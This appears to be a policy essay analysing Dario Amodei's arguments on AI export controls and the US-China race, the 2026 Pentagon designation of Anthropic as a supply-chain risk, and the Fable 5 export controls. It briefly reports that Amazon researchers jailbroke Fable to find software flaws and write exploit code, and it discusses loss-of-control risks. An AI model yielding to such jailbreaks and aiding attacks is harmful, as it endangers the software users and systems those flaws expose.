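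The Marines would win because they have rifles, though, not because they know how to design them. Amodei is more convincing about countermeasures. Other states could build drones to shoot down drones, or better defences against hacking, but he argues in the January essay that these would not be good enough without the help of comparable AI. That seems right for hacking at least, where a defender has to find the vulnerabilities before the attacker does.

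Amodei worries that whoever is ahead when AI starts building AI could pull further ahead. Suppose algorithms become four times as efficient every year and a follower is three months behind. The leader's algorithms are then 4^0.25, or about 1.4, times as efficient as the follower's. If AI speeds up progress tenfold, the same three-month gap equals 2.5 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the leader's algorithms are 4^2.5, or 32, times as efficient.

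So a three-month lead could matter far more later than it does today, but the follower still reaches the same point three months after the leader. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses those months to stop the follower, or if the follower runs out of something it needs.

Amodei thinks China would run out of chips. In January 2026 he estimated that China was several years behind the United States in making frontier chips in quantity, and he expected powerful AI to arrive within that time.

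Nvidia and some officials saw the same rivalry as a reason to sell chips to China. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to develop its own, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Amodei compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. The comparison assumes that chips are comparable to weapons, which is the point in dispute, since most uses of a chip are harmless. He gives a better reply in a footnote, where he says China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever anyone sells it, so sales won't make it dependent on American chips.

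Amodei thinks that nobody can stop the development of powerful AI. Even if every company in the democracies agreed to halt, he expects autocracies would carry on, and he sees no way to enforce a deal with them. But if the autocracies lack chips, the democracies have more time to build AI carefully. He thinks this buffer could last a few years at most, because after that China will have its own chips.

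This last step makes export controls a safety policy, and it is probably the most attractive part of the argument. But Amodei doesn't discuss a problem with it. In the DeepSeek essay, the United States and its allies could build on their lead to become dominant, while in 2026 they can use it to proceed more cautiously. They can't use the same months for both. If they have a two-year lead and delay for one year, one year is left, and if AI is improving itself by then, they give up far more progress during the delay than they would in an ordinary year.

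Chip controls also don't ensure that American companies use the extra time well. A company two years ahead of China may be only two weeks ahead of an American rival, so it may still have reason to rush. Amodei wants laws and industry standards to restrain this domestic race, and the controls improve safety only if those laws exist.

In June he extended the plan to a coalition, much like the entente he had proposed in 2024. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, deny them to adversaries, and defend one another. They would also have to renounce AI-powered repression. He called two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step towards controlling the supply chain.

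### Would nuclear weapons protect everyone else?

China has nuclear weapons, and so do several of the countries that might fear it. If a nuclear power can always threaten to retaliate, it can defend itself without any geniuses, and the argument fails at its first step.

Amodei isn't sure that the threat of nuclear retaliation would still work. Powerful AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. An aggressor might also take over a country gradually through propaganda and surveillance, without provoking retaliation. Or it might attack with a swarm of drones and bet that the victim wouldn't start a nuclear war in response.

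An attack on the submarines would have to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has ten of them at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one survives to fire back. Even at 99% per submarine, the attacker faces roughly a one in ten chance of nuclear retaliation, and it can't rehearse the attack to check the 99% figure.

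I think the worry about bluffing is stronger than the worry about submarines, as it doesn't need AI to defeat the weapons at all.

Governments have always struggled to use huge weapons to deter small attacks, and drone swarms would make this harder. Amodei concludes only that the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence. That is reasonable, but it weakens his claim, because a nuclear state without comparable AI can't be sure of defending itself, but that doesn't make it helpless.

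The same doubts apply to China's weapons if the United States gets ahead. That gives Beijing a motive for the kind of sabotage that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes.

### Which owners are dangerous

Amodei ranks the possible owners by how much they should worry people, based on their access to AI, their existing political power, and any history of repression.

Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party controlling the "country", because China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government, and already uses AI for surveillance, including against the Uyghurs. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. Amodei fears that AI would remove this limit on dictators' power.

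Democracies with advanced AI come next, for much the same reason. Their citizens are protected partly because turning an army on the public takes the cooperation of many people, and AI tools need very few people to operate them. Amodei still wants to arm democracies, but he compares them to an immune system that may attack the body it protects. He says they should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their enemies, and he rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely.

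Undemocratic countries that host large data centers for foreign companies rank third. They can't train leading models, but they could seize the data centers and use the AI "geniuses" running there.

Amodei lists AI companies fourth, and admits that this is awkward to say as the head of one. These companies control the data centers, train the models, know best how to use them, and in some cases have hundreds of millions of users, whom they could try to brainwash. But they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, and much of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal or look very suspicious.

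If Amodei's list ranked actors only by their access to AI, the AI companies would come first. A government in third place would have to seize what the companies already run. The companies rank so low because they have no police or soldiers, but that is a good reason only if police and soldiers still matter, and Amodei suggests elsewhere in the same essay that a drone army could replace them. If he is right, he should probably move the companies up the list. He does ask for close scrutiny of the companies, and suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware.

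### Why not one country each?

In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei why the United States and China shouldn't both have a country of geniuses in a data center (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*).

Amodei gave two reasons related to war. If attacking is easier than defending, either side could destroy everything, as with nuclear weapons but worse. And if nobody knows whose AI would win, each side might think it had a 90% chance of winning and decide to fight.

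Suppose the two states are disputing something worth 100, and a war would do 20 worth of damage to each. A state that expects to win nine times out of ten values the war at 70 (90 − 20), so it won't accept a settlement worth less. If both states think this, they want at least 140 in total, but there is only 100 to share. If they agree that the odds are 90 to 10, the stronger one still wants at least 70, but the weaker one expects a net loss from fighting (10 − 20) and should accept what is left.

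In this example, peace holds because both sides agree about the odds. A large and obvious lead would produce that agreement, and parity might too, if both sides could see it. A small lead that nobody knows how to measure could be worse than either. Amodei's reasoning therefore supports a clear American lead much better than a narrow one.

His other reason was repression. He feared a world divided in two, with one half under a totalitarian government that nobody could remove.

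Patel objected that this seemed to be an argument against letting AI spread anywhere. Amodei replied that it would spread eventually, and that he cared about the starting position. He expects a moment, or short period, when AI gives one side a large advantage in national security. The powers will then negotiate over the rules, openly or not, and he wants democracies to have more leverage. Patel wasn't sure such a moment would come. In their interview three years earlier, he had kept asking about a turning point two or three years away, and progress had just continued.

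Patel also pointed out that the West had chosen to trade with China in the 1970s and 1980s. China stayed authoritarian, but over a billion people became much better off. Amodei answered that democracies could sell autocracies the cures that AI discovers without selling them chips or data centers. He expects powerful AI to make economic growth easy to achieve, but not political freedom.

Patel's most damaging point was that a government like North Korea's might keep power with AI much worse than everyone else's, since watching and frightening its own citizens may not require genius-level AI. If so, chip controls could preserve a military lead but do very little for people in China, whom Amodei describes as the most likely victims. Amodei had no real answer beyond the hope that technology might one day give everyone in a dictatorship a private AI that protects them from surveillance. The case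 for the controls therefore has to rest mainly on the threat to other countries.

### Who gains from talk of a race?

Transformer argues that technology companies sold Washington the idea of an AI race with China because it served their interests. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided it was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety testing, warned that the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI's proposals to the White House for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times.

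Transformer names Amodei as a key figure in spreading these ideas and argues that they misrepresent what China is doing. The AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for AI, concentrates on getting AI into ordinary industries and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says the Communist Party's view of AI is instrumental, focused on what the technology can do for the party's goals in five years' time. Kyle Chan of Brookings says Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and physical uses such as robots, and Kwan Yee Ng of the consultancy Concordia AI thinks this suits a country with strong industry and fewer advanced chips. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a serious state project to build AGI would require.

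A claim can be true even if it benefits the people who make it. Companies also profit on both sides of this dispute, since Nvidia cites the same race as a reason to sell chips. The first three steps of Amodei's argument don't require China to be racing now, only that China would use powerful AI if it had the technology. Official plans also don't settle whether China is racing, since several Chinese chief executives, including DeepSeek's, say they want to build AGI.

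The criticism is more damaging to the last step of Amodei's argument. He assumes that China would keep developing AI whatever the democracies did, which is why he thinks a buffer is the only way to gain time. If Beijing regards AI as something like electricity, it may be more willing than he supposes to accept limits on the most dangerous kinds of development, and talk of a race could make it less willing.

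The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that spreading a technology through the economy matters more than inventing it first. On this view, China's plan is a sensible way to become powerful, and Amodei is focused on the wrong contest. A lead of a few months would not matter, but a country would still need a great many chips to run AI in every factory and office.

Amodei accepts that AI takes time to spread, though he expects it to spread faster than any earlier technology. A better reply to Ding is that if AI can do research to improve itself, as electricity could not, being first might bring an advantage that inventing the dynamo didn't. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether AI will improve steadily, which fits Ding's view, or improve itself, which fits Amodei's.

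### Repression at home and threats abroad

Another objection is that Amodei confuses an autocratic government with an aggressive one. A state can treat its own citizens terribly and leave its neighbours alone, and democracies have started wars. None of the criteria behind his ranking concerns how a state behaves towards other countries.

He addresses this only briefly elsewhere. The DeepSeek essay adds that China's government "has behaved aggressively on the world stage", and the January essay mentions cyberattacks on Taiwan. A defender could also say that intentions change, and that it would be reckless to let any state become unbeatable because it seems peaceful today. This is a good reply, but China could make the same argument about the United States.

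In what international relations theorists call the security dilemma, one state arms itself for protection, its rival sees preparations for an attack and arms too, and both end up less safe. Amodei means his coalition to defend democracies, but he also writes that it should "contain" autocracies, and its members would cut China off from the technology he expects to determine who holds military power. Chinese officials could reasonably take that as a threat. Amodei never names the dilemma, but his account of how two confident sides end up fighting closely resembles it.

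### What Washington allowed in 2026

US policy in 2026 first went against Amodei's advice, then moved partly towards it. In the month he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, though not its best. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse a licence, but they would now consider each application if American customers had enough chips, an independent laboratory had tested the goods, and China received no more than half as many as American customers.

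Few chips followed. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported in July that a US official described exports so far as a "very small quantity". *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that Beijing was holding back too, preparing to let companies buy a limited number to relieve a shortage of chips for training while still aiming to make its own. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

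This is decent evidence for Amodei's view that chips were a bottleneck for Chinese developers and that China did not intend to become dependent on American ones.

His confidence about smuggling has held up less well. In January 2025 he thought people could hide a billion dollars' worth of chip trade but would find it hard to hide ten billion, and that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. The research firm SemiAnalysis now estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, that is 750,000 to a million chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a single company, Megaspeed, and wrote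 that some of the chips may have ended up in China.

Until November, Chinese companies could use restricted chips without smuggling them, by renting access over the internet to data centers in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this gap. A data center anywhere in the world now needs a licence to supply large amounts of advanced computing to a company headquartered in China, and existing suppliers have 90 days to get one. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. Because officials think buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil are more likely to pass advanced chips on, the rule also requires licences for sending chips to those countries, with an exception for American companies.

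The rule took effect on 19 November. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia had also just stopped shipping its approved chips to China, without explaining why or saying whether it would resume. By the end of the year the policy was much closer to what Amodei wanted, but it was too recent to have affected any model China had released.

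### Three months behind

Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model whose weights anyone can download, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. He based the estimate on benchmark scores published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

In January 2025, Amodei estimated that DeepSeek was 7 to 10 months behind, but he used a different method, so the two estimates can't show whether the gap has shrunk. If Raschka's estimate is about right, it seems to count against the claim that chips are the bottleneck. Defenders of the controls can answer that the gap might have vanished without them and that the controls leaked badly. Both answers are fair, but they also mean that the 2022 to 2026 controls provide little evidence that stricter ones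 would work.

Raschka's estimate leaves out the models that companies keep to themselves, so the true American lead is probably longer than three months. The estimate also measures how clever each genius is, not how many there are. A developer with a modest number of chips can train a very good model and run some copies, but running millions of copies takes a huge number of chips. Export controls may therefore do more to limit how many geniuses China has than how clever they are. Having fewer geniuses would make China less of a threat in a long war or an economic contest, but it may still have enough for hacking.

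A three-month lead in AI would give an army much less of an advantage than Amodei's comparison with the Marines implies, because no army could build and learn to use decades of new weapons in that time. Taken literally, the comparison equates three years of AI progress with the roughly 500 years of military technology between medieval swordsmen and the Second World War. At that rate, three months are worth about 40 years, more than the gap that Aschenbrenner saw between the two sides in the Gulf War.

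Three months is also far less than the few years Amodei hoped democracies could spend being careful. If an American developer with a three-month lead paused for a hundred days to make sure its geniuses were loyal, China would catch up before the developer finished.

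## When the US government treated the developer as the risk

Amodei's plan to keep democracies ahead assumes that American developers and the American government are on the same side. On 27 February 2026, a month after Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. Amodei had ranked AI companies fourth among the owners of a "country of geniuses" to worry about. The government was treating his company as a threat, using laws Congress had passed to keep saboteurs out of military computers.

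### Two uses that Anthropic refused

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it made an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

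In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

Amodei refused the two uses for different reasons. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he argued that AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life, a use the law had not anticipated. He objected to autonomous weapons mostly because the models weren't reliable enough yet. He thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. A better model could therefore remove his objection to autonomous weapons, but it would make his objection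 to surveillance more serious.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If both sides meant what they said, they were arguing about who decides, not about any planned operation. But Parnell's assurance didn't fully address Amodei's worry, because buying people's data is legal.

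Matters got worse after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in a raid on 3 January. Someone from Anthropic discussed the operation with an executive at Palantir, a contractor that supplies Claude to the military. The executive took this as disapproval and reported it to the Pentagon. Anthropic denied objecting to the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon the same before it took any action.

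Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February and called the threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. Their effects did conflict, because the designation would have removed Claude from the Pentagon's systems and the Act would have kept it there. But the government could consistently see Claude as both dangerous and essential, since it can depend on something whose owner it distrusts, and dependence is most worrying in that situation.

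On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and said it was trying to dictate how the military fights. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. That night, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified work.

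### What the designation does

Hegseth also announced that companies that do business with the military could not do any with Anthropic. Anthropic runs its models on computers belonging to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all have Pentagon contracts, so the ban could have shut the company down. The law did not give him the power to impose such a ban. His formal letter in March excluded Anthropic from supplying products or services for national security systems, either directly or through a contractor. A company that sells software to the Pentagon can't use Claude for that work but can use it for other customers.

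Congress passed the first law that Hegseth used, Section 3252, because it worried in 2010 that a global technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The law concerns the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system to spy on it or disrupt it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions gave foreign intelligence services and terrorists as examples of adversaries. To use the law, the secretary must also find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Anthropic said the government had never before applied the label to an American company. Hegseth also used a broader law from 2018, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

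Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, set out the reasons in a four-page memo dated three days after the public announcement. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, leaving the Pentagon with "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He said the risk grew as Anthropic insisted on its terms, asked for a role in approving operations, became hostile in the press, and questioned the use of Claude in an operation.

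Lin found very little evidence for this. Once the Pentagon has a copy of Claude, Anthropic can't change it, switch it off or see what users ask it. To alter its behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon would test before using. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. That left only the argument that the Pentagon couldn't trust Anthropic. Yet two days after writing the memo, Michael sent Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

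### Two laws and two rulings

Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which violates the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition of a supply-chain risk in Section 3252.

A month later, a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas read that law as covering the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive. Anthropic had no hidden way into Claude, but this made no difference because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and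 the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever.

This is a better argument than Michael's, because it doesn't require Anthropic to reach into a running system. But it applies to every AI developer, since they all decide in training what their models will refuse to do. Judge Karen Henderson made a similar point in her dissent, warning that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. She thought the law was meant for deception and sabotage, not for a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

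Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition. But the courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that it was responding to Anthropic's public statements, while the D.C. Circuit found that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term.

The September ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department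 of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### If AI is like a nuclear weapon

A few days after Hegseth's announcement, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* that a clash of this kind was to be expected. He started with international law, which he thinks means little because nobody can enforce it against a strong state. The United States can bomb Iran, but it can't bomb North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. His argument about Anthropic goes roughly like this:

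Premise 1: A state will not tolerate an independent power under its jurisdiction that could rival its own military.

Premise 2: AI may become as important a source of power as nuclear weapons, or more so.

Premise 3: Anthropic insists on deciding for itself how its AI is used.

Conclusion: If AI develops that way, Anthropic must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy it or remove Amodei.

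Amodei had compared selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and for Premise 2, Thompson took the comparison literally. He argued that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have every incentive to destroy that company. He reasoned similarly that if AI matters that much and China can't get the chips, China has a reason to destroy the factories in Taiwan that make them, so that nobody else gets them either.

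Thompson didn't want Anthropic destroyed, and he called Hegseth's ban an extreme measure. He also said that AI models obviously didn't yet rival the US military. His argument is about where AI is heading, so it can't justify what the government did in February 2026, when by his own account the dangerous power did not exist. His prediction is fairly plausible, and Aschenbrenner made a similar one in 2024, with no dispute between a company and the Pentagon to prompt it, when he argued that no government would leave superintelligence to a start-up.

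Thompson considers too few options. Private contractors help run America's nuclear weapons laboratories, and private utilities run nuclear reactors. The government controls them through contracts, licences and inspections. Thompson could answer that this is the subordinate position he has in mind. But a subordinate contractor can still turn down work, so Anthropic could accept that position and keep both of its restrictions.

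Thompson also made a democratic argument, which doesn't depend on AI being like a bomb. Voters elect the president and Congress but did not elect Amodei. Thompson shares the worry about surveillance but wants Congress to address it by passing laws, which would be the best solution. Until Congress acts, though, "all lawful uses" includes anything it hasn't forbidden, and Amodei argued that the law had fallen behind.

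The economics writer Noah Smith put the power argument more dramatically, writing that if Anthropic won the race to superintelligence and kept control of the result, Amodei would be "the Emperor of Earth". When asked what this had to do with the supply-chain designation, Smith replied, "Nothing." He called Hegseth a thug but said that states couldn't give up their monopoly on force. His admission that the designation was a separate matter was useful because it distinguished the reasons a government might have for controlling AI companies from this government's reasons for punishing Anthropic.

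### Is a refusal a bid for power?

Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, rejected Premise 3, replying that refusing some uses of a product isn't the same as claiming power for oneself. The court record mostly supports him. Anthropic's restrictions were promises in a contract, which it had no technical means to enforce, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, so the company didn't have a veto over what the Pentagon did.

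Two things count against this. Until OpenAI signed its agreement, Anthropic was the only company whose models the Pentagon could use in classified settings, so for a while its refusal mattered more than an ordinary supplier's would. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander in an emergency would understandably dislike having to call a company for permission.

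Simply not buying Claude would have solved both problems. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* that the Pentagon had many less disruptive tools and chose the designation as a punishment. Dean Ball, who had helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, also called the designation "a massive punishment", even in its narrower final form. He feared that start-ups hoping to sell to the Pentagon one day would avoid Claude. Lin found nothing in the government's record about which milder measures it had considered.

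Katsas gives the best answer for the Pentagon. Contractors build Claude into their own products, so cancelling Anthropic's contract would have left Claude throughout the military's systems, and checking every use would have been slow and expensive. That explains why the Pentagon wanted a rule covering its contractors, but not why Trump ordered every other agency to stop using Claude.

Some people thought Anthropic contradicted itself by calling for regulation and then objecting when the government took charge. The commentator Rohit Krishnan found it absurd to say you are building a nuclear weapon and not expect the government to take control of it. Rob Wiblin, who had interviewed Karnofsky about AI takeover in 2023, correctly replied that someone who wants AI regulated can consistently oppose this measure. Someone who supports food inspections can still object when an inspector closes a restaurant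 because its owner criticised him.

Krishnan's remark still works as a prediction. Anyone who tells governments that a technology is as powerful as nuclear weapons should expect them to want it, and can't choose who will be in office when they start to believe the claim.

### The export controls on Fable

The government stepped in again on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using two versions of a new model that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defence against hacking. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the order covered foreigners inside the United States and its own foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationalities in real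 time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

This export control was unusual because it treated letting a foreigner use a model as an export, even if the foreigner was in California. Amodei had long argued for export controls on chips, and this one applied to his company's product.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They had found a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable find software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) described reports that the White House was worried about China's access to Mythos. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reported that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities and said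 it had damaged the government's trust.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed no ability unique to Fable. In its tests, weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could write the same code. If so, keeping Fable from China wouldn't have denied China this ability. Officials may have feared that the same trick would unlock something worse, but Anthropic said their letter gave no details.

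The controls lasted less than three weeks. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that, in exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards for future models. It also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models for testing.

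Officials cited national security and a loss of trust in Anthropic for both actions, but their other complaints were nearly opposite. In February, the Pentagon complained that Claude came with too many restrictions. In June, the Commerce Department feared that Fable's restrictions were too easy to get around. The positions are compatible, since a government may want unlimited use of a system for itself and strict limits for everyone else. Thompson's theory that states want control fits demands for both fewer and stronger restrictions, which makes it hard to test.

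Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a fragile truce. By then the government was hardly treating Anthropic as a saboteur. Lin noted news reports from around April that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using an earlier version of Mythos. At the end of the year, Anthropic was still suing the Pentagon while working with other parts of the government.

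### Did the country image play any part?

There is no good evidence that the "country of geniuses" image led the government to treat Anthropic as a risk. The government included Amodei's January essay in its court record, so officials had at least collected it, but Lin cites it for its discussion of surveillance and autonomous weapons. Officials' stated reasons concerned contract terms, Anthropic's behaviour towards the press, its influence over future versions of Claude and, in June, a jailbreak. None of these reasons depended on AI running as millions of copies or outperforming Nobel laureates.

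Mowshowitz argues that Hegseth doesn't believe in "geniuses in a data center". That is a guess, but the designation supports it. If Anthropic were about to command a country of geniuses, removing Claude from the Pentagon's computers would not stop it. Anthropic would keep its model weights, staff and access to data centers, and the military would have less AI capability than before. Hegseth's wider ban might have crippled the company, but he had no legal power to impose it. Using the Defense Production Act, which he threatened but didn't do, would have been closer to what follows from Thompson's argument.

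Trump and Hegseth made a securitising move. They told the public that Anthropic was endangering soldiers' lives and the president's command of the armed forces, and they responded with measures the government normally reserves for foreign enemies. Their audience was divided, since federal agencies obeyed within days while the courts split. But the threat they described was a disobedient contractor, and they could have made the same argument about a company that refused to sell them ordinary equipment such as trucks.

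The image matters more to the commentators' argument, because it makes Premise 3 sound stronger. Anthropic's two restrictions would be terms of service for a product, but they look more like an unelected ruler's foreign policy if Claude is a country. Amodei wanted a national security adviser to take the country seriously, and an adviser who did so would soon ask who governs it. In 2026 Anthropic mostly governed Claude, so the image gives a government a reason to take control of the company as well as to heed its warnings.

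## Whether the proposed policies match the threat described

In January 2026, Amodei proposed a modest first response to the danger of losing control of AI. He thought "the right place to start" was with transparency laws, which make developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

Shakeel Hashim objected the same week, in Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, that the policies did not seem to match the warnings. Amodei expected powerful AI in one or two years. He wanted transparency first, so that lawmakers could learn enough to write stricter rules later. But California didn't pass its transparency law, SB 53, until September 2025, 34 months after the release of ChatGPT. If a light law took nearly three years, Hashim saw no reason to expect a much stricter law in less than a year.

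Hashim found a similar mismatch in Anthropic's conduct. Amodei listed undemocratic countries with large data centers among the owners to worry about, yet let those countries invest in his company. He wrote that good governance of AI companies would become crucial, while reportedly planning a stock market listing that Hashim expected to weaken Anthropic's governance. Hashim worried that timid remedies make it easy to dismiss the warnings as hype, which could be a fatal mistake if the warnings are right.

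### Why Amodei asked for so little

In the January essay, Amodei argued that overly detailed laws could turn into "safety theater", and that extreme demands tend to produce a backlash. He gave a fuller explanation in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help to make biological weapons or act against humanity, but did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A law written then might have missed the worst risks and needlessly burdened companies.

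He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. He says that when a company commits to a fixed list of requirements, items that hardly matter can easily take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from it. A law is harder to rewrite than a company's own policy.

Amodei also thought that politicians wouldn't have accepted more, because AI still looked to most of them like the latest consumer app. Hashim had complained that Amodei switched between calling transparency wise and calling it all that was politically possible. The difference matters because Anthropic can simply support transparency if it is the wisest policy, but ought to tell lawmakers that it falls short if it is merely the most they will accept. In June Amodei did tell them, conceding that the earlier measures were "not enough".

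Uncertainty is a good reason to avoid writing detailed rules but a weaker reason to avoid creating broad powers, since a law could let an agency stop a dangerous model without listing every test in advance. Amodei proposed roughly such a law five months after the January essay.

### The proposals of June 2026

Amodei said the evidence had changed. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding security flaws that he took it as proof that AI models were now tools of national strategic importance. He expected biological risks to follow soon, and loss of control perhaps soon after.

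Amodei asked for mandatory testing, by a qualified outside body, of every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. Amodei also wanted safeguards against political favouritism, an understandable concern given that his company was suing the Pentagon. Developers would also have to protect their models' weights from theft and report incidents promptly.

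The essay's other proposals address different parts of the threat. Amodei wanted courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, to oversee autonomous weapons, perhaps through a legal panel with an "off switch". He also wanted to ban the use of these weapons inside the United States, stop the government from buying bulk data about Americans, and give anyone facing government action the right to AI as good as the government's. For workers, he suggested insurance that covers the difference in pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job, tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs and, if the losses turn out to be permanent, something like a basic income.

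| Country's role in January | Main proposals in June |
|---|---|
| Enemy | Tests for loss of control; power to block release |
| Mercenaries | Tests for hacking and biological weapons; protection of weights |
| Someone's possession | Export controls; limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance |
| Peaceful trader | Wage insurance, tax breaks, income support |
| Source of upheaval | None specific |

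The coverage is good. Whether the measures are strong enough is harder to say, and Amodei's own comparisons give different answers.

### Aircraft, nuclear material and countries

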